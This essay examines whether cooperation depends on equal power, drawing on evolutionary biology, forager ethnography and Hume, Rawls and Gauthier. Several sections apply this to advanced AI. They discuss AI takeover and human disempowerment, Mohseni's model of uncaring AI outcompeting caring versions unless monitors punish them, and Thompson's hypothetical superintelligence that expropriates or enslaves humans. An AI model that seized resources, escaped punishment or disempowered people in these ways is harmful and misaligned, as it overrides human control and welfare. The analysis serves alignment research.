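# How humans treat those who cannot retaliate, and what it shows about cooperation between unequal powers

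## Why cooperation might depend on equal power

Humans cooperate with strangers as well as relatives, and several theories in biology, anthropology and philosophy attribute this to a rough balance of strength. According to these theories, people treat one another decently largely because a victim of bad treatment can hit back or find others who will. Relationships without that balance test these theories. Animals, conquered and enslaved peoples, infants, old people and disabled people have often lived at the mercy of others, and there is a long record of how they were treated.

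People kill billions of farm animals every year, and the animals can do almost nothing to retaliate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* notes that some philosophers who look for a moral line between humans and other species hope to justify practices that cause animals suffering and death. Yet people also spend years washing, feeding and lifting a parent with dementia, who will never return the favour and could not punish them for stopping. Neither a tendency to mistreat the weak nor a natural concern for the helpless easily explains both behaviours.

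In both cases, a stronger party can impose its will on a weaker one and lose little by doing so. The power gap between them is the difference between what each could do to the other in a conflict.

### The standard routes to cooperation

Costly help is a puzzle for evolutionary theory, because an animal that spends its resources on another should leave fewer offspring than one that keeps them. The oldest solution is kin selection. Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes its bearer help relatives can spread through the copies they carry. Sterile worker ants, in the example that *Evolution of Cooperation* gives, leave no offspring of their own but pass on shared genes by helping the queen. The biologist W. D. Hamilton put the condition into an inequality, which *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* writes as

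*c* < *b* × *r*

Here *c* is the reproductive cost to the helper, *b* is the reproductive benefit to the recipient, and *r* is their relatedness, the probability that a gene variant in one is a copy, by common descent, of the variant at the same place in the other.

Suppose that a woman who feeds her hungry sister raises one fewer child as a result, and the sister raises three more. Full sisters have an *r* of 1/2, so the three extra children count as 1.5, which is more than the one lost, and a gene for feeding sisters spreads. For a first cousin *r* is 1/8, so three extra children count as only 0.375, and a gene for feeding cousins dies out. The cousin would have to raise more than eight extra children for the gene to spread.

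Hamilton's rule does not take strength into account. A father is as closely related (*r*) to a newborn son as to a grown son who could knock him down. Kin selection can therefore explain kindness between relatives of very unequal power, but only where the help increases the recipient's reproduction. The rule does not explain in any simple way why a daughter nurses her ninety-year-old mother with dementia, because the mother will have no more children and the reproductive benefit (*b*) is close to zero.

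Trivers (1971) explained in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* how helping a non-relative can benefit the helper if the recipient later returns the favour. If the helper gives up 1 unit and the return favour is worth 3, the helper gains on average as long as the chance of a return is better than one in three. Trivers argued that friendship, gratitude, sympathy, guilt and "moralistic aggression" (anger at cheats) are adaptations that regulate these exchanges, and that each person has tendencies both to help and to cheat.

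One of his examples is a small cleaner fish that enters the mouth of a much larger host to remove its parasites. When the host needs to leave, it could swallow the cleaner. Instead, as Quillette's *On Evolved Altruism* (2022) recounts, it delays its departure and moves in a way that signals the cleaner to get out. The host gives up a meal and faces a greater risk from predators, but it can have its parasites removed again another day. The cleaner cannot hurt the host, so its safety comes from its usefulness. Reciprocity is therefore possible between parties of unequal strength, but only if the weaker one has something to offer that the stronger one cannot get by force. A steer is worse off than the cleaner fish because people have to kill it to get its meat.

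Reputation extends the exchange to third parties. In what biologists call indirect reciprocity, an individual who helps others is more likely to be helped in return, though not necessarily by those it helped. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* includes this among five mechanisms described by the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak. For example, a merchant who cheats an orphan may lose the business of everyone who hears about it. This can work even if the orphan has no power, but only if the neighbours find out and disapprove.

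Punishment deters bad behaviour more directly. The weaker party may retaliate, or others may punish the stronger party on its behalf, which is third-party protection. Kin and allies provide this protection in small societies, and courts and campaigners also do so in large ones. Retaliation requires some strength, but third-party protection can help someone who has none, provided that somebody strong is willing to step in.

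### Forager bands and their bullies

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who also studied wild chimpanzees, put punishment at the centre of his account of human political origins. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he argues that humans share with the African great apes a disposition to dominate others and to submit to them. Theorists of animal conflict would expect such a disposition to produce ranks. *Dominance in humans* (Zeng et al.) reviews models in which the stable outcome, under many conditions, is that some individuals yield resources to specific others, sometimes after both have assessed each other's fighting ability. Nomadic hunter-gatherers, however, mostly live without bosses. Boehm attributes this to a standing coalition of the rank and file against anyone who tries to become a boss, so that "the weak combine forces to actively dominate the strong".

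The !Kung of the Kalahari, whom the anthropologist Richard Lee studied, use modesty and mockery to keep good hunters from feeling superior. A man who has killed a large animal comes home, sits down in silence and, when someone asks, says he saw hardly anything. The others go out to carry the meat and complain loudly that he has dragged them all that way for a heap of bones. A !Kung healer told Lee they do this because a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief, and one day his pride will lead him to kill a person. The !Kung also make credit for a kill depend less on skill. It goes, along with the tense job of sharing out the meat, to the owner of the first arrow that hit, and the men trade arrows so often that the owner may not even have been on the hunt.

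A man who ignores all this faces harsher sanctions. Boehm surveyed foragers on four continents and found sanctions ranging from gossip and ridicule to disobedience, shunning, expulsion and execution. (*Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* lists similar sanctions as "leveling mechanisms".) One !Kung man, /Twi, had killed three people when the community ambushed him in daylight. The men shot him with poisoned arrows as he lay dying, and afterwards women and men together drove spears into his body. This spread the responsibility over everyone, so his relatives had no single person to take revenge on.

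Weapons make physical power more equal. Size, strength and teeth decide fights between apes, but a small man with a spear or a poisoned arrow can kill a large one from ambush or while he sleeps, and a group can do it with hardly any risk. Boehm's conservative guess is that weapons could change political life by 500,000 years ago, or about 20,000 generations, and he thinks humans were capable of reversing their hierarchies at least 100,000 years ago. Chiefdoms with hereditary leaders began to spread only about 5,000 years ago.

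If Boehm's account is roughly right, human moral feelings developed in a world where almost any adult could kill almost any other and bullies faced retaliation. People still wanted to dominate others, but coalitions restrained them. In many of the larger, settled societies that came later, those coalitions failed and despots appeared. This supports the idea that good behaviour depends on equal power, although the power belongs to the group, so even a frail man is protected if he has armed friends.

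The evidence for this account is limited. Boehm found detailed descriptions of only a few political crises in several hundred forager ethnographies, and he concedes that he has no conclusive evidence for his further hypothesis that this way of life helped genes for altruism spread. The equality was also incomplete, because the rule against bullying applied only outside the family and often covered men more fully than women.

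The idea that cooperation depends on equal power does not easily explain why foragers helped incapacitated non-relatives move camp. The person might die, or the helper might join another band, before the help could be repaid. Boehm says that ordinary reciprocal altruism cannot explain this help and interprets it as a kind of insurance, since any hunter may one day be crippled himself. But he adds that the same people quickly abandoned the incapacitated when shortages forced them to.

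### The equal-power hypothesis

The equal-power hypothesis is that human cooperation evolved among agents of roughly equal power and depends on that equality. The first part could be true even if the second is false. A disposition to cooperate that spread because it was advantageous among equals might persist among unequals, just as the taste for sugar has persisted now that sugar is no longer scarce. Someone could therefore accept all of Boehm's account of prehistory and still expect a modern person with absolute power over another to behave kindly.

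The hypothesis predicts that, other things being equal, treatment worsens as the weaker party loses the ability to retaliate. Other things are seldom equal, because a stronger party may hold back out of need (it profits from what the weaker party supplies), fear (someone would punish it) or care (it values the weaker party's welfare for its own sake). The idea is much older than evolutionary biology. In the eighteenth century, David Hume tied the rules of justice to rough equality of strength.

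In September 2022, Berg, a researcher on AI alignment (the degree to which an AI system's goals match what humans want), published *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* on an online forum. He proposed that researchers work out the computations behind human helpfulness and build a refined version into advanced AI. A reader, whom Berg called Joe, asked whether human values look as they do, and stay stable within a lifetime, only because people evolved and live among many others of about equal power. Berg replied that he hadn't thought much about this, but he took the critique to predict that kindness would be less stable, or less adaptive, where power is very unequal. He compared kindness under those conditions to "generous tit for tat", a strategy for repeated games that copies the other player's last move but sometimes forgives a betrayal. This strategy does badly in environments that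 punish trust.

Another commenter on *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* wrote more bluntly that human prosociality "really requires relatively equivalent power levels" and quickly goes wrong without them, citing how people treat animals other than pets. Someone else in the comments thought that people behave well because other people keep them in check, but later said this was only part of the reason, because benevolent rulers do exist, though not reliably.

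A commenter on *Notes on the psychology of power*, a forum post that summarises research on people in powerful positions, reached the hypothesis from game theory. The commenter argued that proofs that cooperation is beneficial do not settle much if the stronger party can do better by exploiting the weaker one. In the arithmetic used above, a party that can seize the 3 without losing anything has no reason to give up 1 for it. If exploitation has regularly benefited the powerful, evolution should have shaped human brains to take advantage of others. The commenter therefore proposed testing whether people are more likely to exploit others when they have more power over them.

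The same discussion also quotes contrary evidence from Korndörfer and colleagues (2015). In eight studies of large, representative samples, they found that people of higher social class mostly gave a larger share of their income to charity, volunteered more and were more trustworthy towards a stranger in an economic game. They had set out to check earlier psychological studies that found the opposite. But class is a poor measure of power over a particular person. A rich donor usually has no power over the people who receive the money, so the result is stronger evidence against the saying that power corrupts than against the hypothesis.

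People concerned with advanced AI care whether cooperation depends on equal power because they foresee humans becoming the weaker side. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, examines what it would mean for AI systems to seize power in a way that leaves humans disempowered. A superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every task, might have little to fear from them. Berg looks to human nature for a remedy, as does *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which takes innate social and moral drives as a possible starting point. It reasons that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines probably can too. Berg responded to the worry about superintelligence by pointing out that more intelligent people are no less prosocial than others. But even very intelligent people live among others who can punish them,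 so the comparison doesn't test whether cooperation depends on equal power. If human kindness depends on the threat of punishment, an AI that faithfully copied it might not stay kind once that threat was gone. People also dispute whether evidence about humans applies to machines at all.

### The groups that serve as evidence

No group's treatment shows the effect of power alone. Farm animals are the closest to having no means of retaliation, and their only protectors are humans who choose to take their side. But they also belong to other species and cannot argue their case, so anyone who doubts the hypothesis could attribute their treatment to those differences rather than to their lack of power.

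Conquered peoples avoid this difficulty because they differ from their conquerors in far fewer ways. Their strength also varied from one war to the next, so historians can ask whether the terms they received varied with it. Enslaved people were human too, but their owners wanted their labour, so this case involves need as well as a power gap. Many could also run away, work slowly or revolt. Because slavery was legal for centuries before it was outlawed, historians can ask whether the strength of the enslaved, the profits of the owners or the views of third parties had changed.

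Infants are about as helpless as humans can be, but their parents have an evolutionary reason, described by Hamilton's rule, to look after them anyway. Parental love is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis. Cases where parents kill or abandon a newborn, or where strangers take one in, are more informative.

Old people have usually had power and lost it. They may still own property or hold knowledge that others want, and younger adults expect to grow old themselves, so even a selfish person has some stake in how the old are treated. Disabled people vary more than the other groups. Some support a household, while others have had nothing to trade and no means of defence since birth. If someone in the latter position also has no family, kin selection, reciprocity and retaliation cannot protect them, and any protection has to come from third parties or from people who care about them.

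## Need, fear and care as reasons to spare the weak

A stronger party may spare a weaker one out of need, fear or care. Need restrains it only if it could not get what the weaker party supplies as easily elsewhere. Fear restrains it only if the penalty it expects outweighs the gain from bad treatment. A party that acts from care would give something up for the weaker one's welfare even if nobody could repay or punish it.

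The motives often mix (a farmer may be fond of a cow and also want her milk), but they end for different reasons. Need ends when the stronger party finds a substitute, and fear ends when that party finds a way to avoid the penalty. Someone who has nothing to offer, cannot hurt anybody and has no protector gives others neither reason to spare them, so only care counts as concern for the powerless.

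Care can also be absent or negative. In *Perspectives on Violence*, the economist Boulding calls it malevolence when one party feels better off because it believes another is worse off. A factory owner who poisons a river because filters are expensive is merely indifferent to the people downstream. He wouldn't spend money to hurt them, as a malevolent person would. Need and fear can restrain both indifferent and malevolent people.

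### Who does the punishing

The stronger party may fear retaliation by the weaker party or intervention by third parties who protect it. It is easy to mistake the protectors' power for the weaker party's own.

The newborn heir of a powerful family cannot hurt anyone, but a servant who struck him would be in serious danger from his family. The servant's gentleness toward him is therefore no evidence of concern for infants. How the servant treats an orphan in the same house would be a better test. The family may be ready to punish the servant because it cares about the child, but it also needs him if it wants someone to inherit its land.

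A slave who may revolt has some power to retaliate. He might kill an overseer, though he would almost certainly die for it. An owner who punishes less harshly for that reason acts from fear, and probably also from need, because a maimed slave does less work. The owner can reduce the danger with locks, guards and dogs. If he returns to harsher punishments once the guards arrive, he was not holding back out of care.

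Cruelty laws let third parties protect a pet from its owner. An owner who would like to kick his dog, but worries that a neighbour will call the police, holds back out of fear, though most owners presumably act from affection and never think about the law. But nobody passed these laws because dogs threatened them. People campaign for the laws and pay taxes to enforce them even though most of the animals belong to strangers, so the owner's fear may depend on other people's care. Care need not be the only motive, since a legislator might support the law only because he thinks people who torture dogs go on to attack humans.

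Captors feed a hostage out of need, because a dead hostage earns no ransom. The hostage supplies nothing himself, and the captors need him only because his relatives care enough to pay to have him back. If the captors conclude that nobody will pay, they lose their reason to feed him.

In each of these cases the protector also has personal reasons to act. A landlord may defend his tenants because they pay him, a policeman may enforce a law because he would otherwise lose his job, and a campaigner may simply care about the people she defends. A landlord who protects people for their rent will not protect those who pay none.

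### A test for care

Restraint or help is evidence of care if the stronger party gives something up, gains nothing, and would go unpunished if it acted otherwise. A hiker who spends an afternoon freeing a stranger's sheep from a fence in an empty valley, and tells nobody, meets all three conditions. A company that gives money to an orphanage and issues a press release does not meet them all, because it improves its reputation.

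"Gains nothing" must mean gaining no material or social reward. People who care about someone are usually pleased when that person does well, and if that pleasure counted as a gain, no act could meet the condition.

The test is strict, so failing it does not prove that care is absent. A farmer who sits up all night with a sick and valuable cow may love her, but how he treats her once she stops giving milk is better evidence. A daughter who nurses a parent with dementia clearly makes a sacrifice, but she may expect an inheritance, and her neighbours might shun her if she stopped. Cases pass most clearly when the carer has no money to gain and nobody would find out if the care stopped.

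Some acts can also be mistaken for care. The helper may believe that a god is watching, or may be following a habit learned where neighbours were watching. The helper may also expect to benefit later. Boehm suggests that foragers who carried disabled companions were in effect insuring themselves against injury.

Someone who passes the test cares at least a little, but may not care much. A person who would give up a penny to save a stranger's life, but no more, would pass. A model can help work out how much care the weak need, which depends on what else protects them.

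### How much leverage the weak need

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models bargaining between humans and AI systems, with humans as the weaker party. The algebra would be the same for other unequal parties.

The model's no-interaction baseline is what each party would have if the two had never met, and its disagreement point is what each gets if they meet and fail to agree. Suppose a village harvests 100 sacks of grain, and raiders threaten to burn 60 of them unless the village hands over 30. The village's baseline is 100 sacks and its disagreement point is 40. It agrees and keeps 70. Both sides prefer this to a fight and nobody gets hurt, but the village has 30 fewer sacks than if the raiders had never come. Bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point, so a peaceful agreement is weak evidence that the weaker side is doing well.

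In the model the two parties divide one unit of resources. The weaker party receives a share *x*, and the stronger party turns each unit it keeps into as many as κ units of whatever it wants, so κ measures its capability. Three other quantities match the three reasons for restraint:

- θ is the stronger party's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without the weaker party's cooperation. Need is therefore 1 − θ.
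- γ is the damage that the stronger party would suffer if the two fell out, as a fraction of the most it could produce. This is fear. Institutions that punish the stronger party on the weaker one's behalf also raise γ.
- α is care, the weight from 0 to 1 that the stronger party puts on the weaker party's welfare as against its own goal.

The weaker party also needs some minimum share, *x_h*, to be as well off as at its baseline. This can be much less than the whole. If the stronger party's tools make land ten times as productive, a tenth of the land yields as much as all of it did before, so *x_h* is 0.1.

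Now suppose that the stronger party has no care at all. If it leaves the weaker party a share *x* that is large enough to keep it cooperating, it produces κ(1 − *x*). If the two fall out, it has all the resources but produces only κθ, and loses κγ in the conflict. It prefers the agreement only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ − γ. The weaker party can therefore stay above its baseline only if

*x_h* < 1 − θ + γ

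In this example, the weaker party's baseline is *x_h* = 0.1. A stronger party that would lose half its productivity without the weaker one (θ = 0.5) will give up a share of up to 0.5 to keep it cooperating, which is more than enough. If θ rises to 0.95 and the weaker party can do no damage (γ = 0), the stronger party will give at most 0.05, and the weaker party falls below its baseline. If the weaker party can do damage worth a tenth of the stronger party's potential output (γ = 0.1), the limit rises to 0.15 and the weaker party can stay above its baseline.

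Capability (κ) cancels out of this condition, so a wider power gap does no harm if θ and γ stay the same, but Mohseni assumes they won't. A more capable party can do more for itself, which raises θ, and a fixed amount of damage matters less to it, which lowers γ. If the weaker party can destroy one unit of output, that is a tenth of what a party with κ = 10 could make, but only a hundredth when κ = 100. With θ = 0.95, the limit falls from 0.15 to 0.06, which is too low.

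Meeting the condition makes a good agreement possible but does not ensure that the weaker party gets one. Suppose again that *x_h* is 0.1 and θ is 0.5, but that a share of 0.05 is enough to keep the weaker party working and that it would lose half of what it had in a breakdown. A stronger party with all the bargaining power will offer 0.05, and under Mohseni's payoff formula the weaker party ends up with about 62% of its baseline. Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. An agreement that benefited both sides was possible in 62.3% of them, but without care the two sides reached one in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

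The weaker party must also be hard to replace. If a trader can buy rubber from any of ten identical villages, the villages will undercut each other until they get no more than they would without a deal, however badly the trader needs rubber. Partners that become unnecessary can disappear. Mohseni's examples are the working horses that tractors and motor vehicles replaced, and the mitochondrion (the part of a cell that usually supplies its energy) in the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides*. The organism lost its mitochondrion after it acquired a chemical pathway that did the mitochondrion's remaining job.

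### How much care is enough

When the stronger party needs nothing from the weaker one (θ = 1) and has nothing to fear from it (γ = 0), only care can keep the weaker party at its baseline. Leaving it the share *x_h* costs the stronger party κ*x_h* of its own output. In exchange the weaker party gets its baseline welfare, which is 0.632 in the model's units. (The figure is 1 − 1/*e*, from the payoff formula.) The stronger party gains from this only if α × 0.632 is more than (1 − α) × κ*x_h*, so α must be at least

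κ*x_h* / (κ*x_h* + 0.632)

For the weaker party to be left a tenth of the resources (*x_h* = 0.1), the minimum is 0.61 when the stronger party is 10 times as productive (κ = 10), 0.94 when it is 100 times as productive and 0.99 when it is 1,000 times as productive. In the last case, the stronger party has to care almost exclusively about the weaker one.

The minimum α depends on the units used to measure output. If the stronger party's output were counted in crates of ten instead of single items, κ = 100 would become κ = 10 and the minimum would drop from 0.94 to 0.61, even though the relationship was the same. Mohseni therefore attaches no meaning to a particular value of α and claims only that the minimum approaches 1 as κ grows, which is true in any fixed units.

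This claim holds only if the stronger party's goals are insatiable. It must always have a use for more resources, and as it becomes more capable, the value it gets from one more unit must grow without limit compared with what the weaker party would get from it. If the value of its goal does not grow with its capability, the minimum in this example is about 0.14 at every level of κ. Mohseni also computed the median α that the weaker party required in cases where the stronger party was highly independent, had most of the bargaining power and could do great harm in a conflict. The median was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 without them.

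How well people treat the weak may depend on how much they want as well as on how much they care. A household with plenty to eat can feed a stray cat out of slight affection. A rancher who can sell any amount of beef has a use for every acre, so he would leave land to wild animals only if he cared a great deal about them. Someone who wants nothing the weaker party has may also leave that party alone out of indifference. Mohseni accepts this, but points out that a stronger party can harm a weaker one without attacking it, for instance by outbidding it for land and energy.

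Competition among the strong can also erode their care for the weak. Suppose some leave the weak a tenth of their resources, others leave nothing, and each grows in proportion to what it keeps. The callous ones will take over unless they expect to lose at least a tenth of their resources to punishment. If monitors catch half of them, the penalty has to be at least a fifth of their resources. Mohseni derives this for competing versions of AI systems, though whether they would care to begin with is a separate question. The reasoning would apply equally to rival farms if kinder farmers had higher costs and the farms were otherwise alike. Care then lasts only where someone punishes its absence. This brings back a version of the equal-power hypothesis, in which the stronger party has to fear somebody, though not necessarily its victims.

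### Predators that nobody can punish

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) is more hopeful about stronger parties that neither care about the weak nor fear them. He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own and produce. If humans can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the superintelligence buys the zinc. Thompson then assumes that humans cannot punish theft and looks for other restraints on the superintelligence.

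One is exit. Humans may be able to move some of their production to the territory of a rival superintelligence that takes less. Suppose that taking everything yields 10 units in the first year and only 2 in each later year, because people have fled, while skimming a moderate amount yields 6 every year. Skimming is better for the predator if

δ × (10 − 2) ≥ 10 − 6

where δ is the value it puts today on a unit that it will receive next year. It will skim if it values next year's unit at half of today's or more.

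The same inequality applies when people cannot leave but would produce less if they lost everything. A ruler with a long-term stake in their output will tax them but leave them enough to keep working. Thompson takes this idea from economist Mancur Olson's work on predatory government. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software that can restore itself from backups has no natural lifespan.

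In Thompson's last case, the predator has only one chance to take anything. Humans can produce just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. If the predator wants more, it has to pay in advance for zinc they have not yet produced. It will do so if it is patient enough to wait for delivery rather than walk away.

Thompson bases this on a historical case from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), which uses reports by about 20 European travellers to study trade in west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, came inland from the coast to get ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. The traders controlled the supply of guns, most villages were unfortified, and a caravan could rob one and leave before anyone organised a pursuit. The villagers left the rubber and wax in the forest and asked for cloth, tobacco and alcohol on credit. They consumed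 these quickly, so the traders couldn't take them back, and then spent months or years paying off the debt. Leeson argues that credit turned the villagers from targets into "productive assets" whom traders had reason to keep alive and to protect from other caravans. His evidence for this protection is weaker, because his example concerns traders who plundered caravans in revenge for business dealings they thought unjust.

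Credit worked badly when the traders wanted slaves, because villagers could leave other goods ungathered in the forest, but they themselves could still be seized. Leeson notes that travellers rarely mention credit in the first half of the century but often mention it in the second half, after Portuguese Angola had banned the slave trade in 1836 and slavery in 1858. Even then, traders still wanted people. One trader, Hassani, seized ten men and ten goats to clear a debt that a chief could not repay.

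Research in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo supports the idea that a long-term stake restrains armed men. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) found that when demand rose for coltan, a bulky ore that miners cannot hide, armed groups settled at the mines, where they levied customs and provided protection. When demand rose for gold, which is easy to hide, they settled instead in the villages where miners spent their earnings, and taxed people there. Villagers were better off with such a group settled among them.

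A later military operation made it impossible for rebels to go on taxing certain villages. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2025), in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, found that the rebels began to plunder the people they had previously preferred to tax. In another account of this research, *On the Ends of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues conclude that armed groups refrain from arbitrary theft only if they can count on taking a regular income for a long time. The rebels and villagers were the same people as before, and the villagers had not become more threatening or less deserving, which shows that the rebels had protected them for the income.

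### The weak or their usefulness

Thompson and Mohseni disagree less than they seem to, because they use different standards. Thompson asks when the weak can avoid losing everything, while Mohseni asks when they end up better off than if they had never met the strong. If villagers pay a heavy tax to a patient bandit and get nothing back, their situation can meet Thompson's standard but not Mohseni's.

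They disagree about what happens when the strong have little use for the weak. Exit, taxation and credit all require a stronger party that wants what the weaker one will produce later. In Mohseni's model, competition between stronger parties raises their offers only as far as 1 − θ, which falls to zero as they become independent of the weak. Thompson replies in effect that even a superintelligence better than humans at everything would leave them some work, because its own time would be worth more elsewhere. But that shows only that humans would add something. If they add 0.05 and need 0.1, they still fall below their baseline.

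Thompson also suggests that humans could bribe a self-sufficient superintelligence to reduce the harms it causes, such as pollution. It is hard to see what they could offer, since a self-sufficient party has little use for anything they own.

Withholding future production is also a weak defence if the stronger party can force people to work. Leeson's caravans were always on the move, so they could not stand over the rubber gatherers as an owner with overseers can. Thompson accepts that a superintelligence might enslave humans, and argues that a patient master would provide food, healthcare and education as far as these increased what he could extract. By the same calculation, he would stop feeding anyone who cost more than they produced.

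These restraints therefore protect the weak only while they are useful, but that can still benefit them greatly. One traveller whom Leeson quotes complained that villagers with regular access to the coast already had so much cloth that they would sell him nothing, or asked more than he could pay. Buyers' need for their goods was enough for those villagers to do well, and such need may protect people for generations if no substitute appears.

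Need can also protect people who produce nothing, but only if someone who is needed cares about them. A villager too old to gather rubber was of no commercial use to a trader. But if her sons gathered it, and would have stopped work or fled if he hurt her, it was in his interest to leave her alone. A childless old woman in the same village had nothing to protect her from him unless he or her neighbours cared about her.

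## Hume's powerless creatures and the limits of justice

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a species of rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak in body and mind to resist them. However badly people provoke them, the creatures can never make anyone "feel the effects of their resentment". Hume concluded that humans would have a duty of humanity to give them "gentle usage" but would owe them no justice. The creatures would have no rights or property, would have only human kindness to protect them, and would have to hand over anything a human wanted.

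The passage belongs to a longer argument that justice exists only because it is useful. By justice Hume mostly means rules about property. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, lists three: people keep what they hold, goods change hands only by consent, and promises bind. Hume tests his claim by imagining situations where such rules would do no good. Nobody divides up the air, because there is enough for everyone. If people cared about their neighbours as much as themselves, they would not need boundary stones. After a shipwreck, survivors may grab whatever keeps them alive, whoever owned it before. Then Hume turns to the powerless creatures. His reasoning has five steps:

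1. Rules of justice bind people only where it is useful to observe them.
2. They are useful between parties who can harm each other, because each gains from the other's restraint.
3. The creatures cannot harm humans, whatever humans do to them.
4. Humans would therefore gain nothing by restraining themselves, so rules of justice would be useless here.
5. Humans owe the creatures no justice, though they still owe them humanity.

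The fourth step counts only what is useful to the humans, though a rule against taking the creatures' food would be extremely useful to the creatures. Hume answers that humans and creatures would not form a society, which "supposes a degree of equality", but this comes close to assuming what he set out to prove. His interpreters disagree about how much of the argument rests on self-interest. Hume made the creatures rational, so on any reading they lose their claim to justice because they are weak.

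### Humanity and justice

Hume considers humanity a natural virtue. People feel some of what others feel, through what he calls sympathy, and this inclines them to help. He calls justice an artificial virtue because a single just act may please nobody. A poor man who repays a rich miser does no visible good, and his act has value only as part of a general practice of repaying debts. People adopt the practice because each of them gains from it, and later come to disapprove of anyone who breaks it.

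Sugden argues that a duty of humanity can be as strict as a duty of justice, and that the two kinds of duty differ in the feelings that cause them rather than in their moral force. Hume thought that a father must look after his children and that a rich man must share some of his surplus with people in need. In Hume's day every British parish had a legal duty to support its destitute, funded by a local property tax.

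Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, doubts that the sentiment of humanity protects the weak well enough. Sympathy can extend to any creature that feels, but people mostly act on it for those close to them, and Hume called them "naturally very limited in our kindness and affection". Humanity also sets no minimum amount of help and does not specify which of the weaker party's interests count. Hume's account does not require the stronger party to give way when those interests conflict with its own. The parish pauper was better off than Hume's powerless creatures in this respect, because the law made ratepayers contribute whether or not they felt sympathy.

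### Animals, Native Americans and women

Hume wrote that this was "plainly the situation of men, with regard to animals", and left others to decide how far animals can reason. He wrote that Europeans' great superiority over Native Americans had "tempted" them to imagine themselves in the same position, and that they had thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. The wording implies that the Europeans were wrong, but, as Sugden points out, Hume never explained why their conduct was unjust as well as inhumane. His theory allows the explanation that Native Americans could fight back and were strong enough for colonial governments to sign treaties with them. If so, a more complete European victory would have ended the injustice without making the conquerors any kinder, which is an awkward result for his theory.

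In many nations, Hume continued, men kept women in a condition like slavery and allowed them no property. Men acting together were strong enough to do this everywhere, but women could usually "break the confederacy" by winning over individual men with their "insinuation, address, and charms", and so came to share men's rights. Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, suggests that Hume was thinking chiefly of men and women when he made equality of power a condition of justice, since his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* had not mentioned this condition.

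Limongi (2025), in *Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume*, reads the three cases as degrees of exclusion. Animals are least able to make their resentment felt, and women, who live with the men who rule them, are most able. She also cites an essay in which Hume tells of Scythian women who chained up their husbands while they were drunk and blinded them so that the men could never rule again. Hume called this barbarous but blamed men for abusing their authority. Charm is gentler than violence, but it also depends on women having something that men don't want to lose. The women's case therefore fits Hume's view that people get rights when they have some power.

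### Rawls and Gauthier

The American philosopher John Rawls called conditions of this kind the "circumstances of justice" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). *The Circumstances of Justice* (Taylor, 2014) defines them as those that make human cooperation both necessary and possible. Like Hume, Rawls included moderate scarcity and conflicting interests, and he assumed that people are similar enough in power that none can dominate the rest.

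Rawls thought that the strong should not get better terms. In his theory, principles of justice are those that people would choose if they didn't know their own talents or social position, and he denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" was a conception of justice. But he assumed that every citizen cooperates fully over a whole life. He put aside "for the time being" disabilities severe enough to prevent this, but he did not rule that people who have them lack claims, since he did not expect any account of justice to cover every case of right and wrong.

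In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier derived morality from the constraints that rational, self-interested people would accept in return for the same restraint from others. He acknowledged that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". They offer able adults nothing that those adults could not get without an agreement. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, quotes Gauthier's advice to trust the theory when intuitions conflict with it.

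Gauthier's exclusion is more severe than Hume's. As Taylor notes, justice and morality have the same scope in Gauthier's theory, so there is no separate duty of humanity toward those it excludes. A father may still love his disabled child, but under this theory a stranger who feels nothing for the child has no moral reason to help, unless neglecting the child would wrong someone who can contribute.

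### Objections and replies

Allen Buchanan, in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990), rejected the idea that people must be able to help or harm others before they have claims of justice. In a subject-centred theory, those claims rest on features of the person, such as needs or the capacity to lead a life, rather than bargaining strength. He also objected that a person's ability to contribute depends partly on how others have organised society. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, gives the example of someone who cannot walk, who is much less disabled where buildings have ramps instead of stairs.

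A defender of mutual advantage can reply that contributors have reason to build the ramp whenever it lets more people work, but as Eriksson points out, this is true only if they gain more from the extra work than they pay for the ramp. And some people could contribute very little however society was organised. Buchanan thinks this makes no difference to what others owe them, while Gauthier thinks it determines what they are owed. Facts about disability cannot resolve that disagreement, because it is about whether usefulness matters morally.

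Martha Nussbaum extended the objection to the whole social contract tradition in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She argued that if equals draw up the rules for their own benefit, they leave out disabled people, animals and poor nations. She included Hume in this criticism, although he did not believe in a founding contract. She proposed instead that society owes each person, as a matter of dignity, a list of basic capabilities such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings.

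Limongi replies that Hume did not simply accept these exclusions. He called male rule a "severe tyranny" and described how the boundaries of justice widen as people have more to do with one another. She adds that, on Hume's own theory of sympathy, any feeling creature that lives among humans can make its resentment felt to some degree. This defends Hume's character better than his argument, because he wrote of the *effects* of resentment. A farmer who hears a pig scream may feel some of its distress, but the pig cannot retaliate.

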